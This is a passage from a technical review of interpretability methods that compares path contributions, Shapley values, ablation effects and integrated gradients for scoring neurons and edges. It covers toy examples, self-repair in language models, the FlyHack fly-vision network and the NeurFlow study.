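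Adding up the paths through a hidden neuron gives its conductance, and adding up those that start at an input gives its integrated gradient. The paths that pass through neuron $j$ and then neuron $k$ in the next layer give an edge score:

$$C_{j \to k} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial A_k}\,\frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_j}\,\frac{dA_j}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

Here $y$ is the output. The score of an edge between two groups is the sum of the scores from each member of the source group to each member of the target group. The researcher can change either group without affecting the remaining edges. All these scores measure influence on the output. To measure influence on a target instead, the researcher can end the paths there and treat the target's activation as the output.

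Liu and colleagues credit the path formula to an earlier method called influence paths, published in 2020. They add the general rule for summing paths into larger parts and an algorithm for finding the strongest paths.

### A small network where path contributions are Shapley values

The toy model in Liu and colleagues has two inputs, $a$ and $b$, which reach the output $d$ directly and through a middle neuron $c$:

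$$d = a + b - ab$$

The neuron $c$ computes the product. We give each path its own copy of its input so that we can patch one path without affecting the others. If the subscript 1 marks the copies on the direct paths and the subscript 2 marks those on the paths through $c$, the output becomes $a_1 + b_1 - a_2 b_2$. At the point $(\alpha a, \alpha b)$ on the straight line from zero to the input, the gradient of the product term with respect to $a_2$ is $-\alpha b$. Multiplying by $a$ and integrating over $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 gives $-ab/2$ for the path from $a$ through $c$. The path from $b$ through $c$ gets the same score.

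With $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, the output is 1. The table compares the contributions with two forms of path patching. Removing one path measures its effect when all the others are present, while keeping only one path measures its effect when all the others are at the baseline.

| Path | Contribution | Shapley value | Remove one | Keep one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a to d | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a to c to d | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
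| b to c to d | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| b to d | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | −1 | 3 |

Removing either path through $c$ eliminates the whole product of −2, so the remove-one scores include it twice. Keeping only one of these paths leaves no product, so the keep-one scores omit it. The Shapley value averages the two cases, so each path gets −1.

In the toy model, path contributions equal Shapley values because the output is multilinear in the copies of the input. Owen's formula requires the same condition, but for sources instead of paths. Without multilinearity, path contributions and Shapley values can differ. For example, the three-source ReLU target has one path from each source, and its path contributions are its integrated gradients (2.4, 0.8 and 0.8), not its Shapley values. The toy model therefore illustrates the equality but is not evidence that it will hold in ordinary ReLU networks.

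The toy model also shows that a score of zero can be misleading. The paths from $a$ contribute 1 and −1, so $a$ gets a total of 0, but removing $a$ raises the output from 1 to 2.

### Path contributions in trained networks

Liu and colleagues tested the method on networks trained to recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The main network had 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 128 neurons. They focused on a neuron in the first hidden layer that was active on images of the digit 3 but had little effect on the logit for 3. They used a black image as the baseline.

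To see how patching effects depend on the rest of the network, they patched each of the neuron's 100 strongest paths in 3,001 contexts. One context left the other first-layer neurons unchanged, and each of the rest set a different random selection of them to the baseline. The path contributions stayed close to the patching effects, and the differences were much smaller than many of the variations between contexts. Simultaneously patching all the neuron's positive paths, all its negative paths, or all 16,384 paths also changed the output by about the sum of their contributions.

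This is encouraging, but it is not a direct comparison with Shapley values. Computing Shapley values would also require contexts that remove different combinations of the neuron's own paths, and contexts in which most of the first layer is absent, whereas no neuron in the experiment had more than a 50 per cent chance of removal. The results are averages over all test images of a 3, which may hide disagreements on individual images.

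The neuron had little net effect because its paths carried strong positive and negative contributions that nearly cancelled. To see how common this was, Liu and colleagues added up the absolute contributions through each first-layer neuron and divided by the absolute net contribution. The ratio was roughly three times as large for separate paths as for edges into the next layer, with nearly the same results in networks trained from three random starting points. Splitting an edge into paths cannot lower this ratio, so only the size of the increase is informative. A score for an edge between groups combines even more paths, so a value near zero could mean that the connection is weak or that its strong positive and negative contributions cancel.

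They also found cancellation in a convolutional network fitted to recordings from 36 cells in a mouse's retina. The network's two hidden layers have 16 channels each, so there are 256 edges between them. For the typical cell, the sizes of the positive and negative contributions added up to 6.2 times the net output.

Liu and colleagues also measured how few parts could account for half the output of the digit network. It took less than 0.1 per cent of paths, around 1 per cent of edges, or nearly 10 per cent of the neurons in a layer. They conclude that the network's computation is much sparser at the level of paths. This is true as a fraction, but the network has about 1.6 billion paths, and 0.1 per cent of them is 1.6 million. By comparison, 1 per cent of the edges between two hidden layers is about 164, and 10 per cent of a layer is 13 neurons. A graph that a person has to read would therefore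 need far fewer parts if it showed edges or neurons instead of paths.

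## What does removing one component at a time show, and what does it miss?

Setting one part to its baseline while the others keep their actual values gives that part's remove-one effect. The opposite experiment starts with every part at its baseline and restores one of them, which gives the keep-one effect. If $N$ is the set of all parts and $v$ is the payoff:

$$R_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}), \qquad K_i = v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset)$$

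The removed component can be a neuron, a group of neurons changed together, or an edge. Removing an edge changes only the input its target receives.

### Two terms of the Shapley average

The keep-one effect is what a part adds when it joins first, and the remove-one effect is what it adds when it joins last. With $n$ parts, a given part joins first in $1/n$ of the orders and last in another $1/n$, so each effect has a weight of $1/n$ in the Shapley average. The Shapley value is therefore the average of the two effects when there are two parts, but with twenty parts they carry only a tenth of the weight, and the rest goes to what the part adds to coalitions of intermediate size.

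For the target $\text{ReLU}(3a + b + c - 1)$, with every source at 1 and with $b$ and $c$ as one group, the effects are:

| Part | Keep one | Remove one | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| {b, c} | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Sum | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the target's activation of 4, because they count the bias of −1 once. The remove-one effects leave the bias out, and the keep-one effects count it twice.

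The earlier proof that the Shapley value is unique split the payoff into simple pieces, each of which appears only when every member of some set is present. In general, the remove-one effect gives the whole piece to every member of its set, while the Shapley value divides it equally among them. The keep-one effect includes only the piece that a part produces alone. The difference $R_i - K_i$ is therefore the sum of the pieces that part $i$ shares with others.

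### Redundant and jointly necessary inputs

Two small targets, both with sources $a = b = 1$ and baselines of zero, show how far the effects can differ. In the redundant case, either source is enough to bring the target to 1:

$$t = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$$

In the jointly necessary case, the target needs both:

$$t = \text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$$

| Case | Target with no sources | With one | With both | Keep one | Remove one | Shapley value |
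|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Jointly necessary | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Ablation gives both redundant sources zero, as in the logical OR example that introduces Shapley Flow. Keep-one effects are zero for both jointly necessary sources. The Shapley value and integrated gradients give every source 1/2 in both cases, so neither can distinguish redundancy from joint necessity. The ablation effect $R$ and the keep-one effect $K$ can do so together, because their difference $R - K$, which is the interaction between the sources, is −1 for redundant sources and +1 for jointly necessary ones.

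With many sources, the difference between a source's two effects is harder to interpret because shared contributions can cancel. If a source is redundant with one neighbour and depends on another, its two effects may be equal even though it interacts with both.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this contrast to sort the edges of a circuit. It searches for important edges twice, once by putting values from a corrupted prompt into the normal run and once by doing the reverse. Edges that only the first search finds form AND gates, where the target needs every source. Edges that only the second search finds form OR gates, where one source is enough. Edges that both searches find add their signals. In the paper's experiments, OR gates typically connect backup routes for the same function, while AND gates often connect routes for different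 functions that are all needed.

The sorting works only if both searches are equally strict, since otherwise some additive edges end up in the wrong class. The sorting also forces intermediate cases into a single class. In the three-source example, $a$ adds 2 alone and 3 when it joins last, so it is neither fully independent nor strictly necessary.

### Strong edges in a chain

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024), Mueller discusses redundant causes and a second problem, which matters for graphs: removing $a$ may leave the output unchanged even if removing $a$ changes $b$ and removing $b$ changes the output. His example is a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. The boulder caused him to duck, and ducking saved him, but he would also have survived without the boulder.

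A network can do the same thing. Let $b$ copy $a$, and let the output be:

$$y = 1 - \text{ReLU}(a - b)$$

With $a = 1$, the output is 1. Cutting the edge from $a$ to $b$ or the edge from $b$ to $y$ lowers the output to 0, but removing $a$ altogether leaves it at 1. A chain of strong edges is therefore not evidence that the output depends on the component at the start of the chain.

Conversely, a method that keeps only parts with a large effect on the output can leave a node unexplained. An earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M, a small language model, included a feature that promotes the next item in a sequence but had no edges leading into it. Mueller changed the payoff from the output to that feature's activation. The new graph showed the model building the feature in steps, from detectors of single numbers to detectors of lists of numbers to detectors of increasing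 sequences.

### Self-repair in language models

Redundancy is common in language models. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a named person plays. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. They then compared the fall in the logit of the model's preferred answer with the layer's direct effect, which is the amount the layer adds to that logit when nothing else changes.

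Removing a layer usually did less damage than the loss of its direct effect alone, even though removal can also disrupt later layers. When McGrath and colleagues ablated layer 18 on one prompt, for example, layer 20 contributed more than before, and some later MLP layers (the layers of ordinary neurons between attention layers) suppressed the answer less. Together, these changes restored about 70 per cent of the loss in the middle of the network. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training, can't explain this, because the model was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues warn against treating a part as unimportant because its removal has little effect.

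In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda found the same behaviour for single attention heads in several model families, on ordinary training text. They measured self-repair as a head's direct effect on the correct logit minus the drop in that logit when the head is removed. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from one word to the next and sometimes exceeded the direct effect, in which case removing a useful head improved the prediction.

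Some of this repair happens without any backup, because language models rescale their activations before producing an output. Removing a head often makes the total signal smaller, so the rescaling amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30 per cent of self-repair to this effect.

A well-known case is the two-names task in GPT-2 Small, where three attention heads copy the correct name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the correct name normally leads the other by 2.57 logits, and that removing all three heads changes this lead by only 0.28 because eight backup heads take over. Removing the three heads and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

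Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and remove-one effect in the intact model as an irrelevant part. To find backups, they measure each head's removal effect with the three main heads present and again with them absent, then rank heads by how much the effect grows. They score the ranking by the probability that it places a random backup above a random other head, where 0.5 is chance. The new method scores 0.94, compared with 0.60 for ordinary ablation and 0.58 for EAP-IG. But the method requires knowing the main heads in advance. When the researchers instead used three other heads chosen to cause similar damage when removed, the score fell to about 0.40.

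A Shapley value can give a dormant backup credit, but only if the backup can respond when the main part is removed. Suppose that a main part $p$ has activation 1, a backup computes $q = \text{ReLU}(1 - p)$, and the output is $p + q$. In the intact network, $q$ is 0. If the coalitions use activations from the intact run, $q$ stays at 0 and so does its Shapley value. If $q$ recomputes its activation when $p$ is missing, the payoffs match the redundant case above, and each part gets 1/2. It is debatable whether the backup deserves half the credit for an output to which it sent nothing. That split would be misleading in an account of that particular run, but reasonable in an account of what the network can fall back on.

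### Backups or standing opposition?

Backups may not actually switch on when a part is removed. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue that later parts already counteract the ablated part in the intact model, and that removing it only ends this counteraction. Suppose a part $c$ adds 1 to the output and a later part always subtracts $0.7c$. Removing $c$ lowers the output by only 0.3, even though the later part's rule has not changed.

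To test this, they changed the activation of a few important neurons in small steps while four language models judged statements true or false. They write the contribution of a later part $r$ as:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the important neurons carry no information about true or false, and −1 when they carry the opposite signal. A negative slope $\gamma_r$ means $r$ contributes more as the signal weakens. Of 81 later parts, 68 had a slope that clearly differed from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to the contributions at three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the contributions at values between them fairly well.

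This is good evidence against backups that stay off until a threshold is reached, at least in this task. It is weaker evidence against dormant backups in general, because a part with $\text{own}_r = 0.5$ and $\gamma_r = -0.5$ contributes nothing in the intact model and still lies on a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues chose their 81 parts for their obvious link to words about truth, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

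Parts of a model can oppose each other without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), Patrawala, Feng and colleagues found that neighbouring layers partly reverse each other's output on ordinary text in five of seven model families. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so this mechanism doesn't explain its backup heads.

For edge scores, it also matters whether one removes a whole source or only its edges. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) compares the two for heads in Pythia-410M that retrieve information from earlier text. Removing these heads made selected backup heads contribute more to the output. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected later heads left the backups' contribution almost unchanged or slightly lower. The self-repair seen after removing a source therefore does not reliably predict what happens after cutting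 one of its edges.

### Granular Concept Circuits

In image networks, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, use remove-one effects to score edges between single neurons in adjacent layers. They set one source neuron to zero, run the next layer, and record how far each target falls. If $a^l$ is the layer's activations, $\hat a^l_c$ is the same activations with neuron $c$ at zero, and $f^{l+1}$ is the next layer, the score before rescaling is:

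$$\tilde S_c = \max\left(0,\; f^{l+1}(a^l) - f^{l+1}(\hat a^l_c)\right)$$

Kwon and colleagues then divide each score by the total of all the scores. They call the method a first-order approximation and acknowledge that testing all combinations of sources would show more, but the number of combinations doubles with every added neuron.

To test whether an edge connects neurons with related meanings, the method also collects the images that most activate the source and those that most activate the target, then calculates what fraction of the source's images are also in the target's set. It keeps an edge only if this overlap and the removal score are both high enough. Starting from neurons that are unusually active on the image in question, it follows these edges forward through the network and builds a separate circuit from each starting neuron. For a photograph of a scoreboard, three of the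 circuits correspond to the sky, flags and a clock.

To test the circuits, Kwon and colleagues switched off every neuron in them and measured the average logit on 100 images. In ResNet50 it fell from 17.17 to 6.41, compared with 15.66 after switching off the same number of random neurons and 16.12 after switching off neurons outside the circuits. The circuits clearly contain neurons that matter to the network's output. But this is weak evidence about the edges, because the circuits start from highly active neurons, which probably matter regardless of the edges between them.

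A separate test removed and restored edges in the last block of ResNet50 in order of their removal scores. Removing the top edges lowered performance and restoring them raised it, but ranking edges by a score based on gradient times activation worked slightly better. The comparison favours the gradient score because that score and the test both measure influence on the network's output, while the removal score measures influence on the next layer.

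The formula also excludes every edge through which a source suppresses its target, because it replaces negative values with zero. If two sources are redundant, it gives both a score of zero, so the circuit can omit the connections that activate a target most reliably.

### FlyHack: ranking every connection in a model of fly vision

Researchers usually can't check whether the strongest single edges form a working circuit, because they don't know the true effect of every edge. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) measured all of these effects in flyvis, a network trained to estimate motion in video, with wiring that follows a map of the fruit fly's visual system. Flyvis has about 45,000 neurons of 64 cell types. All the connections from one cell type to another share a single strength setting, which makes 604 connection classes. Each class is therefore an edge between two neuron groups, although biology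 rather than an algorithm defines the groups.

Dhawan removed each class separately in ten trained versions of the network and measured the change in the network's motion output for moving stripes. He then ranked the classes, kept only the top ones and set all the others to zero. He tested the remaining connections on eight short clips and counted the test as a success if they reproduced at least six. They reproduced a clip if the network's output had a direction within 45 degrees of the original and a speed between half and twice the original, without runaway activity.

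Ranking connections by the true effect of removing each one took a median of 320 connections to succeed, more than half the network. Integrated gradients also took 320, and EAP took all 604. Greedily building a set by repeatedly adding the connection that helped most did not succeed within 60 connections in any of the ten networks.

The true ranking contains no estimation error, so its poor result is due to what it measures. Each effect is the loss from removing one connection while the other 603 are working, but the test switches most of those off. The experiment did not include Shapley values, so it is unknown whether averaging over coalitions would have found smaller sets. Setting hundreds of connections to zero can also produce activations that the network never normally has, which would make any small set look worse.

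A related search suggests that joint effects are part of the problem. The goal was to preserve the direction preferences of the fly's motion-detecting cells, starting from a fixed core of cell types. Adding whole cell types succeeded in six of the ten networks, after four to nine additions. Adding single connections failed in all ten within 60 additions, partly because the score counts only full successes and so may not rise until several connections are in place. Yet when Dhawan pruned the six successful sets, only 13 to 31 of the added connections were necessary to keep the result, so small sets existed that the one-at-a-time search had missed. The success criterion was lenient, however, and only two of the six sets of cell types passed when he also required responses of roughly normal strength.

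#### The effect of the replacement value

The results were very different when the removed connections carried their average signal from the same clip instead of zero. The greedy search then succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections. But only three of those 16 sets contained any route from the light-sensing cells to the output, so the other 13 could not have been processing the image. The answer was coming from the averages, which differ between clips.

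Dhawan therefore preferred averages from separate clips of stripes moving in other directions. For single removals, the choice of average changed the sizes of the effects much more than it changed which connections ranked highest. About 16 of the top 20 connections were the same under both kinds of average. EAP scores had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the true effects when both used the separate averages, but only 0.13 when the scores assumed a replacement value of zero. With matching averages, integrated gradients had rank correlations of 0.57 and 0.39 on the two behaviours tested. EAP's advantage in predicting single removals is unsurprising, because it uses only the gradient of the intact network.

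### When ablation is the right measure

Ablation directly measures what happens when one component is removed and everything else stays in place. An engineer who wants to delete an edge to make a network smaller, or to stop an unwanted behaviour, needs exactly that number. Mueller likewise suggests that effects on the output may be enough for pruning or editing a model. If self-repair through a backup prevents most of the damage, the small effect is the correct prediction, and a Shapley value of 1/2 for a redundant edge would exaggerate the damage from deleting it.

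A remove-one score predicts only the effect of deleting that edge alone. After one of two redundant edges is removed, the other's score rises from 0 to 1, so deleting every edge with a low score could destroy the behaviour. Anyone who plans to delete several edges should measure the effect of removing them together, or measure the remaining edges again after each deletion. If a deleted edge will carry zero, the test should also set it to zero, because replacing its signal with an average measures the effect of a different change.

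## What did the NeurFlow study find when it compared scores for edges?

Cao and colleagues tested seven ways of scoring edges in their NeurFlow study. Integrated gradients predicted the effects of knocking out neurons better than five of the others and about as well as Gradient SHAP. This is probably the most direct comparison so far between a Shapley-style score and other scores for connections between layers, but the study did not compute Shapley values themselves.

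### From image patches to neuron groups

NeurFlow explains one class of images at a time. For the class "bee", it collects images that the network labels as bees and cuts them into overlapping patches of full, half and quarter size, roughly 2,500 in all. A neuron's concept is the set of patches that activate it most. If $\text{rank}_a(v)$ is the position of patch $v$ when one sorts the whole collection $\mathcal{D}$ from the strongest activation of neuron $a$ to the weakest, the concept is:

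$$\mathcal{V}_a = \{\, v \in \mathcal{D} : \text{rank}_a(v) \le k \,\}$$

The default for $k$ is 50. Removing a set $S$ of neurons from the layer before changes the target's activations, so different patches may come out on top. Let $\mathcal{V}_a^{\overline{S}}$ be the concept after the removal. The core concept neurons of $a$ are the set of at most $\tau$ sources whose removal leaves the least of the original concept:

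$$\mathbb{S}_a = \arg\min_{|S| \le \tau} \big|\mathcal{V}_a \cap \mathcal{V}_a^{\overline{S}}\big|$$

Nobody can search for this set exhaustively, since there are more than $10^{29}$ ways to choose 16 neurons from a layer of 512. NeurFlow instead scores each source with integrated gradients from a baseline of zero and keeps the 16 with the largest absolute scores. The importance score of a source $s$ is:

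$$T(a, s, \mathcal{V}_a) = \sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}_a} \sum_{x,\, y} x \cdot \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial y\left(\frac{n}{N}x\right)}{\partial x}$$

Here $x$ runs over the positions in the source's feature map, $y$ runs over the positions in the target's, and $N = 50$ is the number of steps. The payoff is therefore the target's activation, summed over its feature map and the patches in its concept. The formula scales a single value $x$ and does not show what happens to the other sources. If they stayed at their actual values, the result would be the effect of setting $x$ to zero, which is ablation. Cao and colleagues call the score integrated gradients, so presumably all the sources are scaled together.

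The procedure starts at the class's logit, finds its core neurons in the layer before, then finds the core neurons of each of those, and continues down the network.

Many of these neurons are polysemantic, so NeurFlow also divides each neuron's 50 patches into "semantic groups". It clusters the patches by the average activation of every channel in the preceding layer. It chooses the number of clusters using the silhouette score, a standard measure of how well separated clusters are. It never tries fewer than two clusters, so even a neuron with a single meaning gets two semantic groups.

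NeurFlow then runs a second round of clustering on the semantic groups of different neurons. Two neurons belong to the same neuron group if a semantic group from each is in the same cluster. A neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts can therefore belong to a cat group and a car group.

### From importance scores to group edges

NeurFlow gives a source a separate edge to each semantic group of its target, because a source that matters for the target's car patches may not matter for its cat patches. To calculate an edge's weight, it computes the importance score on the patches of that semantic group alone, $\mathcal{V}_{a,j}$, and divides by the total size of the scores of all the target's core neurons:

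$$w(a, s, \mathcal{V}_{a,j}) = \frac{T(a, s, \mathcal{V}_{a,j})}{\sum_{s' \in \mathbb{S}_a} \left|T(a, s', \mathcal{V}_{a,j})\right|}$$

The weight keeps its sign, and the absolute weights into each semantic group add up to 1. The edge from a source group $G_i$ to a target group $G_j$ is the sum of the weights between their members:

$$W(G_i, G_j) = \sum_{s \in G_i} \sum_{t \in G_j} w(t, s, \mathcal{V}_t)$$

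In this sum, $\mathcal{V}_t$ is the semantic group that placed $t$ in $G_j$.

The division has a drawback, which an invented example shows. A target group contains $t_1$ and $t_2$, one source group contains $s_1$ and $s_2$, and another source group contains only $s_3$. The table gives importance scores, with the weights in brackets.

| Target | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t_1$ | 60 (0.6) | 20 (0.2) | −20 (−0.2) |
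| $t_2$ | 1 (0.25) | 1 (0.25) | 2 (0.5) |

The edge from the first source group is 1.3, and the edge from the second is 0.3. But the importance scores of $s_3$ add up to −18, so the graph would show the second group exciting a target group that it mostly suppresses. The weights count $t_1$ and $t_2$ equally, although $t_1$ receives 25 times as much signal. A source with a weight of 0.5 supplies half of what one target gets from its core neurons, so comparing that weight with a weight into another target means little.

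Overlapping groups cause a smaller problem. A source that belongs to two groups contributes its full weight to the edges of both, so adding up the edges into a target group counts that source twice. NeurFlow's groups also can't be used directly as players in a Shapley game, because each neuron must be added or removed with exactly one group.

### Predicting the effect of a knockout

There is no independent record of how strong an edge really is. Cao and colleagues therefore reasoned that a good score should identify the sources whose removal changes the target's concept most. They measure the change by the fraction of the original patches that stay in the concept, which they call the loss:

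$$\mathcal{L}(S, a) = \frac{\left|\mathcal{V}_a^{\overline{S}} \cap \mathcal{V}_a\right|}{|\mathcal{V}_a|}$$

If 40 of the 50 patches remain after a knockout, the loss is 0.8. A low value means that the removed sources mattered.

The NeurFlow study ran the test on two image classifiers, ResNet50 and GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). The researchers chose ten target neurons from ten classes and knocked out 500 random sets of 1 to 50 source neurons. For each set, they added up the absolute importance scores of its neurons, then calculated how strongly these sums correlated with the loss.

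For single neurons, the correlation was above 0.6 in every layer of both networks and almost perfect in several layers of ResNet50. The correlation fell as the sets of neurons grew. Cao and colleagues consider the results satisfactory because their graphs use only a few core neurons per target.

The decline in correlation as sets get larger indicates that the effects of knockouts are not additive. If the effect of knocking out a set were the sum of the effects of knocking out its members, then for random sets of any given size, the correlation between summed scores and the effects of knocking out the sets would equal the correlation for single neurons, apart from sampling noise.

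Cancellation is one likely reason. Let a target be $t = c + a - b$, and suppose that $a$ and $b$ always have the same activation, say 5 on some patches and 0 on others. Removing either one can change which patches activate the target most. Removing both leaves the target unchanged at $t = c$, even though their absolute scores have a large sum. Signed scores would correctly sum to zero here, but they fail when $a$ excites the target on some patches and $b$ suppresses it on others, because removing both then changes the concept even if the totals cancel.

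NeurFlow's test adds up absolute scores, but its group edge $W$ adds up signed ones, and the two sums can differ a lot in a trained network. In their network for handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues found that one neuron had little net effect on the logit for 3 but a strong net effect on the logits for 8 and 9. Its positive and negative path totals were about as large for 3 as for 8 and 9. Even a perfect result on NeurFlow's test would therefore not have directly validated the group edges. Each test also involved only one target neuron.

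Redundancy, joint necessity and the limits of the measure could also contribute. The measure is limited because once a knockout has displaced nearly all of the 50 patches, removing more sources can displace only the few that remain.

### Six other attribution methods

In an appendix, Cao and colleagues repeated the test with six alternatives to integrated gradients. They averaged the correlations over set sizes up to 50 and compared the methods in the last ten layers of each network. They published the values only as charts but described the outcome in words.

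| Method | How it scores a source | Result against integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | Size of the gradient at the actual activations | Lower correlation |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient computed without negative signals on the way back | Lower correlation |
| SmoothGrad | Gradient averaged over noisy copies of the activations | Lower correlation |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | Share of the target's activation passed back in proportion to each source's contribution | Lower correlation |
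| Knockoff | Whether the source's activations are more informative than those of an artificial copy | Poor |
| Gradient SHAP | Integrated gradients averaged over sampled baselines | Comparable |

Saliency, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad were at a disadvantage in this comparison because, in their usual forms, they measure how sensitive the target is to a source but do not multiply by the source's activation. They give a high score to an inactive source with a steep gradient, even though setting that source to zero changes nothing. Gradient times activation fixes this with almost no extra computation and would have been a stronger baseline, but the comparison did not include it.

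The near tie between integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP is expected, because Gradient SHAP with a single baseline is a randomized estimate of integrated gradients. Cao and colleagues do not specify which baselines they used for Gradient SHAP. If they used zero, the two methods should differ only by sampling noise. The near tie therefore does not show that integrated gradients matches the Shapley value, despite Gradient SHAP's name. The study did not include exact Shapley values or estimates from sampled orders of adding the sources.

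Integrated gradients and the Shapley value might well have given similar scores, however, because NeurFlow scores edges only on the patches that activate the target most, and a strongly active ReLU is on for nearly all of the path from the baseline. For the earlier target $\text{ReLU}(3a + b + c - 1)$, with every source at 10 instead of 1, integrated gradients gives 29.4, 9.8 and 9.8, and the Shapley value gives 29.67, 9.67 and 9.67. The two scores for $a$ differ by about 1%, compared with about 10% when the sources were at 1. Larger differences could still arise from strongly suppressing sources, or from the several ReLUs between one block of ResNet50 and the next. Even if the methods did agree on these patches, that would be little evidence that they agree on weaker inputs, where the bias and the suppressing sources matter more.

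The study also did not compare ablation scores, because it used knockouts to judge the other scores. For single neurons, an ablation score based on the same change in concept would correlate perfectly by definition. For larger sets, the comparison would have helped explain why the correlation declined. The decline would be due to interactions between sources if the summed effects of single knockouts also predicted joint knockouts badly, and to integrated gradients if they predicted them well.

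### Running times

Cao and colleagues also timed the methods on 50 images across all layers of GoogLeNet. They ran this test on a CPU because the software for Knockoff cannot run on a graphics card. Integrated gradients took less time than SmoothGrad and Gradient SHAP. Cao and colleagues say they chose it for NeurFlow because of this speed and its high correlations.

The running times depend on settings as well as on the methods, because all three methods compute a gradient many times and take longer with more steps or samples. NeurFlow uses 50 steps for integrated gradients but does not report how many samples it used for the other two. With the same number of gradient calculations, Gradient SHAP should take about as long as integrated gradients.

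### Sums, averages and trained weights

A group edge's weight could be the average of its members' weights instead of their sum. Cao and colleagues sampled 500 groups of 1, 5, 10, 20 or 50 neurons and checked which version correlated better with the loss. They again averaged over ten target neurons and reported the values only as a chart. They kept the sum, aiming to show that a higher total means a greater impact regardless of group size.

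Mixing groups of different sizes favours the sum over the average, because knocking out 50 neurons usually does more damage than knocking out one, and the total score of 50 neurons is usually larger too. The number of neurons in each group would probably also correlate with the loss. It would be fairer to compare the sum with that number than with the average, because the sum and the average always rank groups of equal size the same way.

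The study also compared integrated gradients with the size of the weights, which earlier work on circuits had used. For 100 target neurons in ten convolutional layers, Cao and colleagues knocked out the 16 sources that integrated gradients ranked highest and, separately, the 16 with the largest weights. The loss was lower on average with integrated gradients, by 0.082 in ResNet50 and 0.013 in GoogLeNet.

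With 50 patches in a concept, the gain over using the weights as scores was modest in ResNet50 (0.082, or about four patches) and negligible in GoogLeNet (0.013, or less than one patch). This result covers only layers with a single convolution between them, where weights work best. Between blocks of ResNet50, there is no single weight to use, but integrated gradients still gives a score.

### What the loss measures

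The loss depends on which patches activate the target most, whereas attribution divides up the activation itself, so the two can rank inputs differently even when the target is a plain sum. Suppose that $t = a + b$, where $a$ is 10 on every patch and $b$ varies from 0 to 2. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients and the Shapley value both give $a$ a score of 10 and $b$ a score of at most 2. But removing $a$ leaves the patches in the same order, so the concept does not change, while removing $b$ gives every patch the same activation, which destroys the concept.

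Both scores are correct as shares of the activation, but they would do badly in the test. The baseline matters more here than the method. If the baseline for each source is its average over all patches, $a$ gets a score of zero and $b$ gets a positive score on the patches in the concept, which matches the effects of the knockouts. NeurFlow uses a baseline of zero, so sources that raise the target's activation equally on all patches may be partly why its scores fall short of a perfect correlation.

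The loss is a reasonable measure for NeurFlow's purpose of finding the sources that give a neuron its meaning. It is less suitable for judging which method best measures how much of a target's activation came from each source.

### Tests of the core neurons

The remaining experiments test the choice of neurons more than the edges between them. In one, Cao and colleagues compared core sets of 10, 30 and 50 neurons with random sets of the same size, using 50 targets per size and 100 random sets per target. Knocking out the core neurons displaced more patches on average in every layer, and only a few random sets did better, by negligible amounts. They take this as evidence that their sets are close to optimal. The result shows that the core sets are much better than chance, but a random set from a large layer will rarely contain many influential neurons, so the comparison gives little indication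 of how much better a smarter search could do.

The choice of 50 patches per concept has little effect on which neurons are identified as core. When Cao and colleagues varied this number from 30 to 190, at least 14 of the 16 core neurons stayed the same on average.

The NeurFlow study also measured accuracy on 50 classes after switching off the core neurons, and after switching off everything else in the layer. Removing the core neurons from layer 5a of GoogLeNet reduced accuracy almost to zero, while removing random neurons there had little effect. Keeping only the core neurons preserved accuracy much better than keeping only random ones, and with 20 or 24 core neurons per target the loss was negligible.

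NeurFlow's core neurons also include many of those selected by the pathway method of Khakzar and colleagues, which chooses neurons for their influence on the output. The overlap is 72 per cent of the pathway method's selection in ResNet50 and 79 per cent in GoogLeNet. For NeuCEPT, a 2022 method that relies on Knockoff, the figures are 49 and 56 per cent. The high overlap with the pathway method makes sense because NeurFlow starts at a class's logit, so each of its targets already has some influence on the output.

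The groups helped explain why ResNet50 mistakes other things for bees. Kim, Mo and colleagues had concluded in 2024, from keywords in automatic captions, that the network associates flower petals with bees. NeurFlow found three groups in a late layer, for pink petals, green backgrounds and bees, and most of the mislabelled images strongly activated the first two. The green background was a new finding. Switching off all the neurons in these groups changed the prediction from "bee" to something else, while switching off random neurons barely affected it. This is good evidence that the groups influence the output, but the experiment removed whole groups, so it did not test the edges between them.

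The group edges have a smaller role. For each group, Cao and colleagues took the groups in the preceding layer with the highest edge weights and gave images from all of them to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can read images. GPT-4o then described how the simpler features combine into the more complex one, for instance in the great white shark. They report that it matched the features correctly, but a fluent description of how two sets of images are related does not confirm that the network connects them that way.

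### Later work

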